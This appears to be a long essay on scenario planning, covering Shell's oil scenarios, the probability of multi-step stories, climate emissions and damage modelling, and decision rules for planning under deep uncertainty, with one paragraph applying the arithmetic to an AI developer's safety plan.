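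In Jefferson's experience, scenarios were mainly useful for talking people out of plans. In the mid-1970s, Shell's chemicals business was considering a large expansion because orders had picked up, and he persuaded its planners that customers were only refilling their stocks. In 1981, senior managers were pressing the refining planners to justify new capacity, and he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to discourage it. These examples are more specific than most in the literature, but they are Jefferson's own account of arguments he won. Company histories seldom mention refineries that were never built, so outsiders may underrate this benefit.

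Jefferson describes failures too. In March 1976 he became convinced that opposition would eventually bring down the Shah of Iran, but only one other member of the scenario team agreed. Wack and Newland, whom he calls "incorrigible optimists", gave too little weight to instability in the Middle East. They preferred a scenario named "A New Belle Epoque", after the prosperous decades around 1900, which most of the team found unconvincing. The revolution in Iran and another oil shock followed. A company with a diverse set of scenarios can still listen mainly to whoever is most charismatic.

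Historians disagree about how much Shell's scenarios mattered. Turnbull reports that Fosbrook doubts whether Wack's scenarios affected Shell's operations and sees them more as a product of business-school teaching. Turnbull replies that Wack's papers show an influence on the company, and that British government archives show an indirect one on ministers. Wilkinson and Kupers take a middle position. They think scenarios about a particular project or country improved decisions, while the famous global ones did so "only indirectly", by making managers readier to discuss awkward possibilities. Shell itself had doubts at times, since it came close to closing the scenario operation at least three times.

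### Changed minds and better decisions

Shell's experience in the 1970s crisis cannot settle the question, because nobody knows how the company would have done without scenarios. A better test would be to ask people for a decision before and after showing them scenarios. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe such a case, in which senior transport experts initially strongly favoured building large freight projects at once. After considering four long-range scenarios, they moved towards more flexible choices, such as setting money aside for particular regions and building some big projects in stages.

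The experts changed their minds, but it doesn't follow that their second recommendation was better. Suppose that a company can build a whole plant now or build it in stages, with these invented profits in millions of dollars:

| | High growth | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plant now | 300 | −200 |
| In stages | 180 | −20 |

If p is the probability of high growth, the whole plant earns 500p − 200 on average and the staged plant earns 200p − 20. Staging therefore earns more on average when p is below 0.6. When p is higher, the company pays for flexibility that it will probably not need. A recession scenario that leads managers to build in stages therefore improves the decision only if they had been too confident about growth. Managers often are, according to Schoemaker and Phadnis, who list overconfidence among the common traps in decisions under uncertainty. An experiment that records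 only a shift towards flexibility would count the shift as a success even when it made the decision worse.

They also describe a chemical producer, Alchemy, that tested its supply chain in Asia against four scenarios around 2011. By mid-2014, its projects that suited most of the scenarios were going smoothly, and it was suspending those that suited only one. This fits the theory, but Alchemy had prioritized the first group from the start, and prioritized projects tend to go better.

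Their other cases resemble Shell in 1972. At a large American transport company, a team wrote scenarios about electric lorries and then hesitated to show them to top executives. One engineer worried that they would look like fiction beside the data and evidence engineers normally present. A city water utility produced scenarios that its operational managers did not know how to use, and when someone proposed another round ten years later, few people volunteered. The magazine strategy+business reports that most companies that create scenarios struggle to base decisions on them.

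The broader surveys are less informative than they seem. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large companies, which found that formal foresight work made firms better at noticing and interpreting change. But foresight includes more than scenarios, and a survey can't easily separate the effect of the method from the habits of firms that choose to use it.

### Five steps at 80 per cent

Storytelling also has a cost, which comes from the way probabilities combine. The invented story of late climate policy has five main steps: postponed laws, bad harvests, a sudden carbon price, the end of new petrol models, and faster pumping by producers with cheap oil. Suppose that each step is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, which is generous. The probability of the whole story is

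0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

A story with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has about a 33% chance of coming true in full, so it is twice as likely to go wrong somewhere. A sixth step at 80% would lower the chance of it all coming true to 26%. Adding detail cannot make a story more probable, because whenever the longer story happens, the shorter one does too.

Readers tend to feel that added detail makes a scenario more likely. A bare claim that the oil price will collapse sounds arbitrary, whereas the version with the harvests and the carmakers gives reasons for the collapse. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging two things together more likely than one of them alone. In their best-known example, people read about Linda, who was deeply concerned with social justice as a student.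 Most then think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. The description makes it easy to picture her as a feminist, and people seem to judge by that picture.

Wack used the same arithmetic against the stories his managers preferred. One of the B scenarios of 1972 assumed business as usual, with oil companies finding enough oil to avoid any crisis. This had seemed a safe assumption until Wack listed what it required. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30% in each oil province. If three provinces all had to succeed independently, the chance would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%. The scenario also required producing countries to deplete their oil willingly for their customers' benefit, and a decade without a war or an accident, because there would be no spare capacity to cover one. Wack called it the "three-miracles"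 scenario.

The arithmetic supports a serious objection to narrative scenarios, which is that a vivid path draws attention away from other paths, including those that lead to the same place. The oil price could also collapse because batteries become cheap or the world economy slumps, and a company that has absorbed the story about harvests may be watching for the wrong signs. Adding more stories doesn't necessarily help. A reader who thinks hard about four mutually exclusive scenarios might come to find each of them 40% likely, which adds up to an impossible 160%.

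Defenders of scenario planning answer, as *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) does, that a scenario is not a prediction, so readers aren't meant to believe it will happen. A story that is only 33% likely can be well worth preparing for. On this view, the conjunction fallacy matters only if someone uses a scenario as a forecast, and whether scenarios should carry probabilities is a separate dispute.

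This is a good rule for using scenarios, but it poorly describes what Shell did in 1973. By then Wack had rejected the futures in which oil stayed plentiful, and he wanted managers to accept that the disruption was coming. He and Newland had earlier gone to a monastery in France to plan how to win over their senior executives. Turnbull says they decided to frustrate their audience for four or five days, until it was ready to agree with them. Newland described scenario work as trying to "manipulate people into being open-minded". Widening people's thinking and convincing them that a crisis is coming are different aims that need different safeguards. The first requires several stories that the audience takes seriously, while the second requires a good reason to believe the one story it is told.

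### When the readers are outsiders

Several of Shell's ideas reached the climate guidance. The TCFD asks for plausible scenarios and does not mention likelihood. Newland and Wack likewise opposed the American habit of attaching probabilities to scenarios. The TCFD also asks that scenarios challenge conventional wisdom, which is a mild version of Wack's attack on the managers' "microcosm", their mental model of the world. The influence may have been indirect, since Wilkinson and Kupers mention an American government estimate that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed derived from Shell's process.

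Shell had found by the mid-1970s that a middle scenario was tempting to choose, long before the TCFD warned of this problem. From 1989 it normally used two scenarios, fewer than the TCFD later advised, and avoided making either one simply the good future or the bad one.

The guidance could not reproduce for investors the conversations between Shell's planners and its leaders. Van der Heijden routinely held long interviews with the leaders to find out what worried them. His successor, Joseph Jaworski, spent his first six months on more than 100 interviews of three or four hours each before he wrote anything. The executives could then argue with the resulting scenarios and ask for changes, and they had the power to act on them. An investor who reads a resilience disclosure has had no such interview and can't question the planners or change the strategy.

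Disclosure also changes the writer's motive. Shell's planners had a reason to make their internal scenarios uncomfortable, since comfortable ones taught nobody anything. A company writing for investors or regulators would usually prefer reassuring ones. The TCFD hoped that the same exercise would improve strategy and inform stakeholders. It may do both, but a board will not be eager to publish a story that unsettles it. Since 1992, Shell has released shorter versions of its global scenarios, but only after the company has had time to profit from the internal ones.

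Shell also used scenarios to influence outsiders well before that, in 1973, when its planners visited the governments of oil-importing countries to warn them of the crisis. The warning was sincere and proved useful. In Turnbull's reading it was also self-interested, because Shell feared that frightened governments would interfere with its business, and it recommended energy-saving policies partly to discourage nationalisation. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a business-history article based on the scenario archive in Oxford, goes further and argues that the scenarios served to persuade governments and the public that multinational oil companies had a lasting and virtuous role. The same archive contains almost nothing on the atmospheric effects of burning oil until the late 1980s, though the article cautions that this does not prove that Shell tried to suppress early warnings. Still, someone who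 had read only the scenarios would have learned far more about threats to Shell than about the harm its product was doing.

The same caution applies to an AI developer's safety plan, where the probability of the whole story matters more than it did for Shell's managers. A scenario about danger can be a fair warning even if its details are unlikely, because other paths lead to the same harm. But a story about coping is reassuring only if the steps it describes are likely to succeed. Suppose a developer describes how it would handle a sudden jump in capability: its tests would detect the jump, staff would report it, executives would hold the model back, engineers would finish the safeguards, and the safeguards would withstand attack. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the plan has about a one-in-three chance of working. Extra detail makes the account more convincing, but each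 added step that has to succeed is another way for the plan to fail.

Backing up one step helps less than one might expect. If the developer had two safeguards for the last step, either of them sufficient and each with an independent 80% chance of working, that step would succeed 96% of the time. The whole plan would still work only about 39% of the time, because each of the four earlier steps has only an 80% chance of success. Outside readers could assess such a plan as Wack assessed business as usual, by listing everything that has to go right and counting how many of those things would be miracles.

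## What do modelled numbers add, and how do they go wrong?

Modellers test a story much as Wack tested business as usual, but more systematically. They turn each part into a quantity and check that the quantities are consistent with each other. Most figures in climate reporting come from this kind of modelling, including a set that central banks adopted in 2024 and had to partly disown a year later.

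### From a story to a number

The usual procedure is called story and simulation. Alcamo (2008), in *The SAS Approach*, describes how it worked in the World Water Vision, an exercise of the late 1990s about the state of the world's fresh water in 2025. Some members of its 17-person panel wanted stories, because the public would read them. Others wanted figures, because engineers would expect them. They did both, in a loop:

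1. The panel drafted a rough storyline for each scenario.
2. The team used its best judgment to convert the storyline into inputs for a model, such as population and economic growth.
3. Modellers ran the model to calculate water use and availability.
4. The team compared the results with the storyline, revised the storyline, and began again.

The second step, converting the story into numbers, is the weak one. The invented oil story in which "carmakers drop petrol models" needs a year and a rate before a model can use it, and two careful people could choose very different values. Alcamo, who sat on the water panel and thinks the combination served it well, lists this conversion problem among the method's drawbacks. The Stockholm Environment Institute adds that the method seems to presume a suitable model already exists. Such models exist for water and climate, but for AI even the measures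 of capability are in dispute.

Climate researchers run the same loop on a larger scale with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines about how the world might develop this century. SSP1 is about sustainability, SSP2 the continuation of present trends, SSP3 rivalry between regions, SSP4 inequality and SSP5 growth powered by fossil fuels. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) describes how researchers get from these storylines to estimates of warming. Each storyline comes with projections of population and income, which researchers updated in 2024. SSP2 now has 9.9 billion people in 2100, a billion more than before. Teams feed these projections into integrated assessment models, which simulate energy use and emissions under assumptions about technology costs and climate policy. Climate models then use the emissions to estimate warming.

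The check against the story comes when researchers choose which run will represent each scenario. According to Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, they picked runs that accurately matched the scenario's description. These are five of the seven scenarios that resulted:

| Scenario | The story in brief | Storyline | CO₂ emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
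|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | SSP3 | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | SSP2 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| High-to-low | Emissions stay high until mid-century, then fall to net zero by 2100 | SSP5 | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Low | Governments tighten policy fast | SSP2 | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Very low | The world aims for 1.5°C with as little overshoot as plausible | SSP1 | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

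Hausfather calculated the warming with a simple climate model, and the full-scale models may give somewhat different results.

### What the numbers make possible

Modelling can test whether a storyline is possible. A story can describe a world that never exceeds 1.5°C of warming, but modellers who start from actual emissions up to 2023 can no longer produce that future. In the very low scenario, warming peaks at around 1.8°C before it falls. The water panel also used its model to test whether a storyline's description of water use was consistent with its assumptions about population and the economy.

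The models also produced similar emissions for variants of SSP3, a fragmented world, and SSP5, a booming one, which nobody could have predicted from the narratives alone. The researchers chose SSP3 for the new high scenario because adapting would be harder in a fragmented world, which made it more relevant to the worst risks. A company would face quite different trading conditions in the two worlds, but the emissions figure alone doesn't distinguish them.

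Figures also let readers compare sizes. On the table's central estimates, rolling back policy raises warming by 2100 about 0.4°C above the medium scenario, and tightening it fast lowers warming about 1.1°C below it. But the range within the medium scenario is 1.7°C wide, because scientists do not know exactly how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the climate. Someone deciding how high to build a refinery's sea wall should probably worry more about that range than about whether governments repeal their climate laws.

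Modellers can also change one input and hold the rest constant. Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through the same climate model, so the drop in the highest result, from 4.7°C to 3.3°C, comes entirely from different emissions assumptions.

Alcamo's remaining argument for models is that their assumptions are written down as equations and inputs that any trained observer can examine, whereas a storyline's assumptions mostly stay in its writers' heads. Three researchers tested this in 2025.

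### One country's data

Economists use a damage function, a formula that converts changes in the climate into changes in economic output, to estimate what warming does to the economy. In April 2024, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz published a new estimate, *The economic commitment of climate change*, in *Nature*. They used data for regions within countries, included day-to-day swings in the weather as well as averages, and estimated how long a climate shock keeps slowing growth. Their central result was that by mid-century average income would be 19% lower than without climate impacts.

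The central banks' Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), whose scenarios many financial institutions use, built this work into the fifth edition of its long-term scenarios that November. The projected loss from warming in 2050 rose from between 2% and 5% of world GDP in the fourth edition, depending on the scenario, to between 7% and 15% in the fifth (NGFS, 2024).

Solomon Hsiang of Stanford University and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, then tried removing one country at a time from the data. The Daily Herald reported that removing Uzbekistan changed the results dramatically, while removing any other country made little difference. In the data, Uzbekistan's GDP fell by almost 90% in 2000. *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), published by the Potsdam Institute, where the study's authors work, traces this to a currency conversion.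 The figures for 1995 to 1999 used market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from a different source, so the series dropped where the two met.

An invented example shows how one bad entry can have such a large effect. Suppose that 100 regions each lose 1% of output in a hot year, but one region's loss is wrongly recorded as 90%. The average loss is then (99 × 1% + 90%) / 100 = 1.89%, nearly double the true 1%. The study used a statistical regression, which is more complicated than an average, but extreme values can distort a regression in the same way.

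| Version | Income loss by mid-century | Loss by 2100 with unchecked warming |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, April 2024 | 19% (likely range 11–29%) | 62% |
| Critics, leaving out Uzbekistan | 6% | 23% |
| Authors' revision, August 2025 | 17% (likely range 6–31%) | |

The critics' figures are those reported by The Times of Central Asia. The researchers accepted the criticism and corrected the Uzbek data, dropped growth figures that spanned two data sources, and added a term to account for economic trends unrelated to climate. They also widened the range, because Hsiang's team and a second critic, Christof Schötz, had pointed out that neighbouring regions tend to move together and so provide less independent evidence than the researchers had assumed. The Potsdam Institute stresses that the central estimate hardly changed. This is only limited reassurance, because the researchers changed the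 method along with the data, and the critics' 6% is now at the very bottom of the researchers' own likely range.

*Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They planned to submit a new version for peer review (Potsdam Institute, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025).

After the critiques appeared in August, the NGFS (2024) posted a notice on its page for the fifth edition saying that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". The notice gave the authors' view and did not mention that the critics had cut the estimated mid-century loss by two-thirds. On the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) issued a longer statement that told users to bear the retraction in mind and listed what it did not affect: most results that concern only the transition away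 from fossil fuels, the short-term scenarios, and the estimates for acute events, which dated from the fourth edition. The NGFS promised an updated method in the next edition, due at the end of 2026, and said a new independent scientific committee would advise on it.

It issued no replacement figures, and it repeated that users are responsible for their own risk management. A bank that had used the fifth edition's physical losses in a 2025 report therefore had a number whose source could no longer be relied on, and no official substitute for about a year. Ortec Finance, which sells climate scenario software to financial institutions, had also built the fifth edition into its data. Some of the largest users avoided the problem because they had been slower to adopt the new edition. The supervisors' stress tests listed in Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, including those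 of the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan, had used earlier editions.

The estimate was wrong, but the quantitative method worked, because Hsiang's team could examine the data and find the error. The estimate reached the central banks' scenarios in seven months, while public criticism took sixteen, and the criticism should have come first. If the paper had said only that warming would seriously reduce incomes, nobody could have found a mistake in it.

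### Losses that look too small

Despite the retraction, many critics think the standard figures understate climate damage. Common Dreams' *Scientists Warn 'Garbage' Models Underestimate Risk of Economic Collapse From Climate Crisis* (2026) describes two reports that University of Exeter researchers produced early that year. One, with the think tank Carbon Tracker, drew on the judgments of 68 climate scientists. Its lead author, Jesse Abrams, argues that current models miss cascading failures and sudden thresholds because they "assume the future will behave like the past". The other, with the British actuaries' professional body, warned that 2°C of warming by 2050 could cut projected GDP by 25%, five times the worst result in the fourth edition of the NGFS scenarios.

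Even with the losses in the fifth edition, the modelled world is surprisingly prosperous. Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions* made this criticism when the scenarios came out. The world stays prosperous because the loss is a share of a much larger future economy. If output would grow by 2.5% a year without climate damage, after 25 years it would be 1.025²⁵ ≈ 1.85 times its present size. A 15% loss would still leave it at 1.85 × 0.85 ≈ 1.58 times its present size, which means growth would average about 1.8% a year instead of 2.5%. That is hard to reconcile with the floods and failed harvests in the accompanying narrative, so the mismatch is worth asking about.

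Part of the explanation is how researchers divide the work. Van Vuuren and colleagues judge their scenarios plausible on the assumption that climate change does no damage, because other teams will use the results to estimate the damage afterwards. They state this openly and note that it matters most for the high scenario. The arrangement is sensible among specialists, but it is risky for a company that takes the GDP line from a 3.3°C scenario and treats it as a description of the economy at 3.3°C of warming.

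The modellers have a reasonable defence. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* treats the retraction as a serious blow but argues that a dispute over the right damage figure does not negate the threat. The NGFS had also disclosed in advance that its model left out sea-level rise and tipping points, which would make the losses larger, and future adaptation, which would make them smaller. The critics' evidence is limited too, because climate scientists are better placed to judge that a model omits something important than to estimate its effect on GDP.

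The omissions probably do make the figures too low at high levels of warming, where there is no past experience to fit a formula to. Newer work points the same way. Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* (2026) reports an international assessment that puts the economic damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide at up to four times earlier estimates. Nobody can say with much confidence how far too low the NGFS figures are, so investors have no single corrected number to use.

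### A worst case called "business as usual"

RCP8.5, published in 2011, is one of four emissions scenarios that climate modellers agreed to share. The 8.5 is its "radiative forcing", the extra energy that human activity traps at the Earth's surface and in its atmosphere by 2100, in watts per square metre. The scenario assumed no climate policy and heavy coal use. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, say its developers meant it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available. Some research papers nevertheless called it "business as usual", which suggested that the world would reach that level of forcing if it carried on as it was.

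"Business as usual" has two meanings, and much of the dispute comes from switching between them. It can mean a world without climate policy, and RCP8.5 was one such world, though an extreme one. *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026) criticises a 2021 passage in which two eminent American scientists defended the label in this sense as "100% accurate". The phrase can also mean what present behaviour leads to. In that sense the label was wrong, and it became more wrong as governments passed laws and solar power got cheaper. RealClimate (2026) points out that a no-policy baseline was natural to study at first, but societies have since acted.

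In Hausfather's calculations, RCP8.5 leads to 4.9°C of warming in 2100, and the scenario that extends the policies of 2025 leads to 2.9°C. Anyone who treated RCP8.5 as the current course overstated warming in 2100 by two degrees.

RCP8.5 still had serious defenders. When it came out, global emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%, so a coal-heavy century did not look absurd. High-end scenarios also show risks that appear only at high levels of warming. The critics' best argument came from two scientists who calculated in 2017 that the scenario needed coal use to increase fivefold by 2100, which they thought exceptionally unlikely.

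In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues called emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor "implausible", citing cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent trends. Pielke rejects those reasons and goes too far in concluding that the old scenarios describe "impossible futures". Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible chance of happening, and they call plausibility a subjective judgment. Hausfather estimates that real progress on emissions explains about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap in warming between RCP8.5's successor and the current course, and that the rest exists because the baseline was never likely.

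The warming projected under RCP8.5 is still possible. In 2013 the IPCC's best estimate for that scenario was 4.3°C late in the century. The new high scenario has much lower emissions, but its range reaches 4.4°C in case the climate turns out to be unusually sensitive. An insurer that tested its plans at 4.3°C did useful work, but it should stop calling the result its expected future.

The mislabelling also made the scenario easier for opponents to attack. In May 2026 Donald Trump announced that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong, although the IPCC had neither made the scenario nor withdrawn it. A scenario cannot be wrong in the way a forecast can, but people who had spent years presenting this one as a forecast could not easily make that point. The new scenarios have plain names, such as "medium", and their designers warn that medium does not mean most likely.

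### When a number informs a reader

Alcamo illustrates false precision with an estimate of 22 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100, which looks like knowledge of that year. The TCFD warns of the same problem when it says models can be "too precise" for a single company. Rounding the figure helps a little, but it matters more that readers can see what the figure depends on and recalculate it when any of that changes.

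Suppose an oil company finds that each 1% loss of world GDP cuts its fuel sales by 0.8%. Using the worst result in the fourth edition of the NGFS scenarios, a 5% loss of GDP, it reports that warming would cut its sales by 4%. A year later it uses the fifth edition, where the worst loss is 15%, and reports a 12% cut. The company hasn't changed, but an investor comparing the two reports would think its exposure had tripled. If the company also publishes the 0.8% figure, the investor can see that the difference comes from the NGFS scenarios and can test other GDP losses, such as 6% or 25%. The 0.8% figure is estimated from mild past conditions and may not hold in a much hotter world, but the company is better placed to estimate it than to predict GDP in 2050.

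Comparisons within one model are usually more reliable than single results. The gap between the best and worst scenarios widened from 3 points of GDP in the fourth edition to 8 in the fifth, so its size was unreliable. But the claim that unchecked warming costs more than a rapid transition would have held in both editions, and that is enough for many decisions.

An accurate end point can also hide the path to it, as with the orderly and disorderly routes to 2°C. The medium and high-to-low scenarios finish within 0.1°C of each other in 2100, but in the high-to-low scenario emissions stay high before the world cuts them to net zero in about fifty years. Landry, Carranza and colleagues at MIT (2019) studied how oil and gas companies use scenarios, and warn in *Climate-Related Financial Disclosures* that relying on outcomes instead of paths leads to overconfidence. Like the TCFD, they found that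 companies often published figures without the context needed to interpret them.

Models differ in structure as well as in inputs, and Landry and colleagues point out that most were built for purposes unrelated to company reports. A range from one model therefore covers only the uncertainty included in that model. The original damage study gave a likely range of 11% to 29%, and the critics' estimate of 6% fell outside it because the range did not allow for errors in the underlying data. Companies can guard against this by running a second model with a different structure and, as Hsiang's team did, removing one input at a time to check whether the result still holds.

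*A user guide to climate-related financial disclosures* (Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, 2020) argues that narrative has to be central to risk methods when the uncertainty is this large. The advice deserves some weight because actuaries make their living from numbers. A company that followed it would publish the narrative beside the modelled result, and would add the model's version and omissions to the inputs that the TCFD encourages companies to publish. In December 2025, a reader with all of this could have identified and discarded the affected figures the same day.

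## How can a plan be tested when nobody agrees on the probabilities?

Climate modellers usually publish emissions scenarios without saying how likely each one is. People who used RCP8.5 filled that gap by calling it "business as usual", which served as a poor estimate of its probability. Scientists had already argued about publishing scenarios without probabilities in 2001, ten years before RCP8.5 appeared.

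### Should scenarios carry odds?

The quarrel was over 40 scenarios of twenty-first-century greenhouse gas emissions, which the IPCC published in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000). Researchers had produced the scenarios with six computer models and a wide range of assumptions, and held that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them. One reason is that modellers leave out whatever they do not know about. The IPCC called such uncertainties "non-quantifiable and irreducible".

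Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, replied that anyone who wants to combat warming must first assess how likely it is. A government deciding how much to spend on cutting emissions needs to know whether the worst scenario has one chance in three or one in a thousand. On this argument, the experts who build the scenarios have a duty to estimate the odds, because otherwise readers will make them up or take them from someone less qualified.

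According to Lempert (2012), in *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses*, many users of the IPCC's scenarios made up their own probabilities by counting the scenarios or giving each the same weight. Suppose that 10 of the 40 scenarios had led to very high emissions. A reader who counted would put the chance of that outcome at 25%. If the modellers had then written ten more variations of those 10, the count would be 20 out of 50, or 40%, although nothing about the world had changed.

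Two months after Schneider's article, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had both worked on the scenarios, argued in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that scientists should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) developed the case in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They accept that scientists can estimate odds for some physical quantities, such as how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide, by comparing climate models with temperature records since 1856. Population, income and technology are different, because each depends on the others and those relationships may change. The twenty-first century may differ from the twentieth as much as the twentieth did from the nineteenth.

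They also doubted that published probabilities would settle arguments, since each side tends to believe the experts whose estimates suit it. People tend to treat a published probability as a fact about the future, even if it only summarises a few experts' opinions.

Schneider's side was right about how readers behave, but that doesn't make the experts' odds any better founded. Lempert later suggested that the two sides had different uses in mind. Someone choosing from a fixed list of options needs some idea of which futures are likelier. People still working out their options and the dangers may do better without odds, since a fight over the numbers can lead them to reject the whole analysis or consider too few futures. Businesses can often use scenarios only for this kind of exploration, but governments find that harder. A company that publishes its scenarios is probably more like a government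 in this respect, because its investors have to decide whether to buy or sell.

### Three rules for choosing a flood defence

Planners can choose a plan without agreeing on the probabilities, but they need a rule for choosing, and different rules lead to different plans. Imagine a coastal city that has to choose a flood defence without knowing how fast the sea will rise. It could patch the existing wall (plan A), build a very high wall now (plan B) or build a medium wall (plan C). The invented losses below are in billions of dollars and include construction and flood damage.

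| Plan | Slow rise | Moderate rise | Abrupt rise | Expected loss (60/30/10%) | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: patch | 1 | 4 | 20 | 3.8 | 20 | 12 |
| B: high wall | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6.2 | 8 | 5 |
| C: medium wall | 3 | 4 | 11 | 4.1 | 11 | 3 |

A plan's expected loss is its average loss, weighted by probability. If the chances of slow, moderate and abrupt rise are 60%, 30% and 10%, plan A's expected loss is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8. This is the lowest of the three plans, so a planner who trusts those odds chooses A.

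A planner who uses minimax loss ignores the probabilities and chooses the plan with the smallest worst-case loss. That is plan B, whose loss never exceeds 8.

Minimax regret also needs no probabilities. A plan's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best plan for that future. If the sea rises abruptly, plan B has the smallest loss, 8, and plan C has a loss of 11, so C's regret is 11 − 8 = 3. C's regret is 2 if the rise is slow and zero if it is moderate. Every other plan has a largest regret above 3, so a planner who wants to limit regret chooses C.

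Under the first rule, moving ten percentage points from slow to abrupt changes the best choice to C. The chances are then 50%, 30% and 20%, and the expected losses are 5.7 for A, 6.4 for B and 4.9 for C. Experts on sea level could easily disagree by more than ten points.

It helps to ask which probabilities would justify each plan. Plans A and C cost the same if sea-level rise is moderate. A is cheaper by 2 if the rise is slow, and C is cheaper by 9 if it is abrupt. If everyone accepts a 30% chance of moderate rise, C has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of abrupt rise is between about 13% and 45%. An engineer who puts that chance at 15% and another who puts it at 40% can therefore both choose C. Lempert and colleagues recommended this use of probability in their 2004 essay. The analyst reports the probabilities at which the choice would change, and readers judge whether the actual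 chance is above or below them.

The two rules that ignore odds also have faults. A planner who follows minimax loss would pay 6 for the high wall even if the chance of abrupt rise were one in a million. Regret depends on which alternatives are listed. Suppose someone adds plan D, moving the whole waterfront inland, with losses of 15, 15 and 1. The lowest possible loss in an abrupt rise is now 1, so the largest regret rises to 10 for C and 7 for B. The planner switches from C to B, although neither plan has changed and nobody intends to choose D. A company that reported only its regret could therefore look better by leaving out an alternative that would have done better.

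### Starting from the plan

Three plans and three futures fit in a table. Real strategies face dozens of uncertain factors, and RAND researchers developed robust decision making to handle them. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions under deep uncertainty, where people do not know or cannot agree on the odds, and not better predictions. Conventional analysts first estimate probabilities and then rank the options. Robust decision making begins with the plan:

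1. The people responsible propose a plan and say what would count as failure.
2. Analysts run the plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions about the future.
3. They separate the futures in which the plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. They describe the failures in terms of a few conditions that people can understand and discuss.
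5. The planners revise the plan to deal with those conditions, and the analysts test it again.

The oil company's reverse stress test looked for the breaking point in one variable, the oil price, while here the analysts search many variables at once. The analysts can still use probabilities at the end, but people then have to estimate only the chance of the conditions that would break the plan.

The fourth step is scenario discovery. An algorithm starts with all the simulated futures and repeatedly trims the range of one factor at a time, so that failures make up a growing share of the futures that remain. The remaining ranges describe the conditions in which the plan tends to fail, and two measures assess that description. Density is the share of failures among the futures that match the description. Coverage is the share of all the plan's failures that match it. A good description scores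 high on both and uses few factors.

Lempert illustrates the trade-off between them with a study of American energy research. Analysts wanted to know under what conditions it would be very expensive to stabilise greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million. They combined three levels of progress in nuclear power with two levels in each of seven other technologies, giving 3 × 2⁷ = 384 futures. The algorithm produced three candidate descriptions of the expensive futures.

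| Technologies that fail to improve | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture | 40% | 100% |
| Carbon capture and transport | 65% | 81% |
| Carbon capture, transport and buildings | 94% | 58% |

Carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from power stations and factories and stores it, fails to improve in 192 of the 384 futures. A density of 40% means that about 77 of those 192 are costly, and coverage of 100% means that no other futures are costly. Adding the condition that transport also fails to improve halves the number of futures to 96, of which about 62 are costly. A description with all three technologies is nearly always right when it applies but misses more than four in ten costly futures. Lempert presents the two-technology description as the scenario, which means that meeting the target could be unacceptably expensive unless carbon capture and transport both improve,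 whatever happens to wind, solar and nuclear power.

The order of work is the opposite of the TCFD's, since the numbers come first and people write the story from them. The writer has to start from the conditions that made the plan fail, so cannot choose a threat for its drama. But the numbers yield only those conditions, not the reason carbon capture would stall or the first sign of it. A scenario in the TCFD's sense is a path, so somebody still has to write that part, with the usual temptations of storytelling. People also choose the plan, the uncertain factors and the definition of failure before the computer runs anything, so some of the narrative work has to come first.

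### A water plan in Southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water in Southern California, and the law requires it to show decades ahead that it will have enough. In 2005 it planned to use 75% more groundwater and more than six times as much recycled water by 2025. It had not considered climate change, so in 2007 RAND helped it reassess the plan.

In the first round, which Lempert describes, analysts ran the plan through 200 futures to 2030 and counted any water shortage as a failure. Of six uncertain factors, three mattered, and only in combination. Shortages came when rainfall dropped by at least 10%, when the amount of rain the agency could capture as groundwater fell by at least 3%, and when the recycling programme missed its targets. The analysts named this scenario "Dry, Flashy, Low-Recycling". ("Flashy" is a hydrologist's word for rain that runs off quickly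 instead of soaking in.)

The analysts then weighed the cost of shortages against the cost of building too much, and estimated that it would be worth paying for extra water efficiency immediately if the scenario's probability was above 25%. Climate models and interviews with staff and local people suggested a probability of about 30%. The two figures were too close to settle the decision, and the analysts concluded that none of the plans they had considered was robust. They then designed plans that could change over time.

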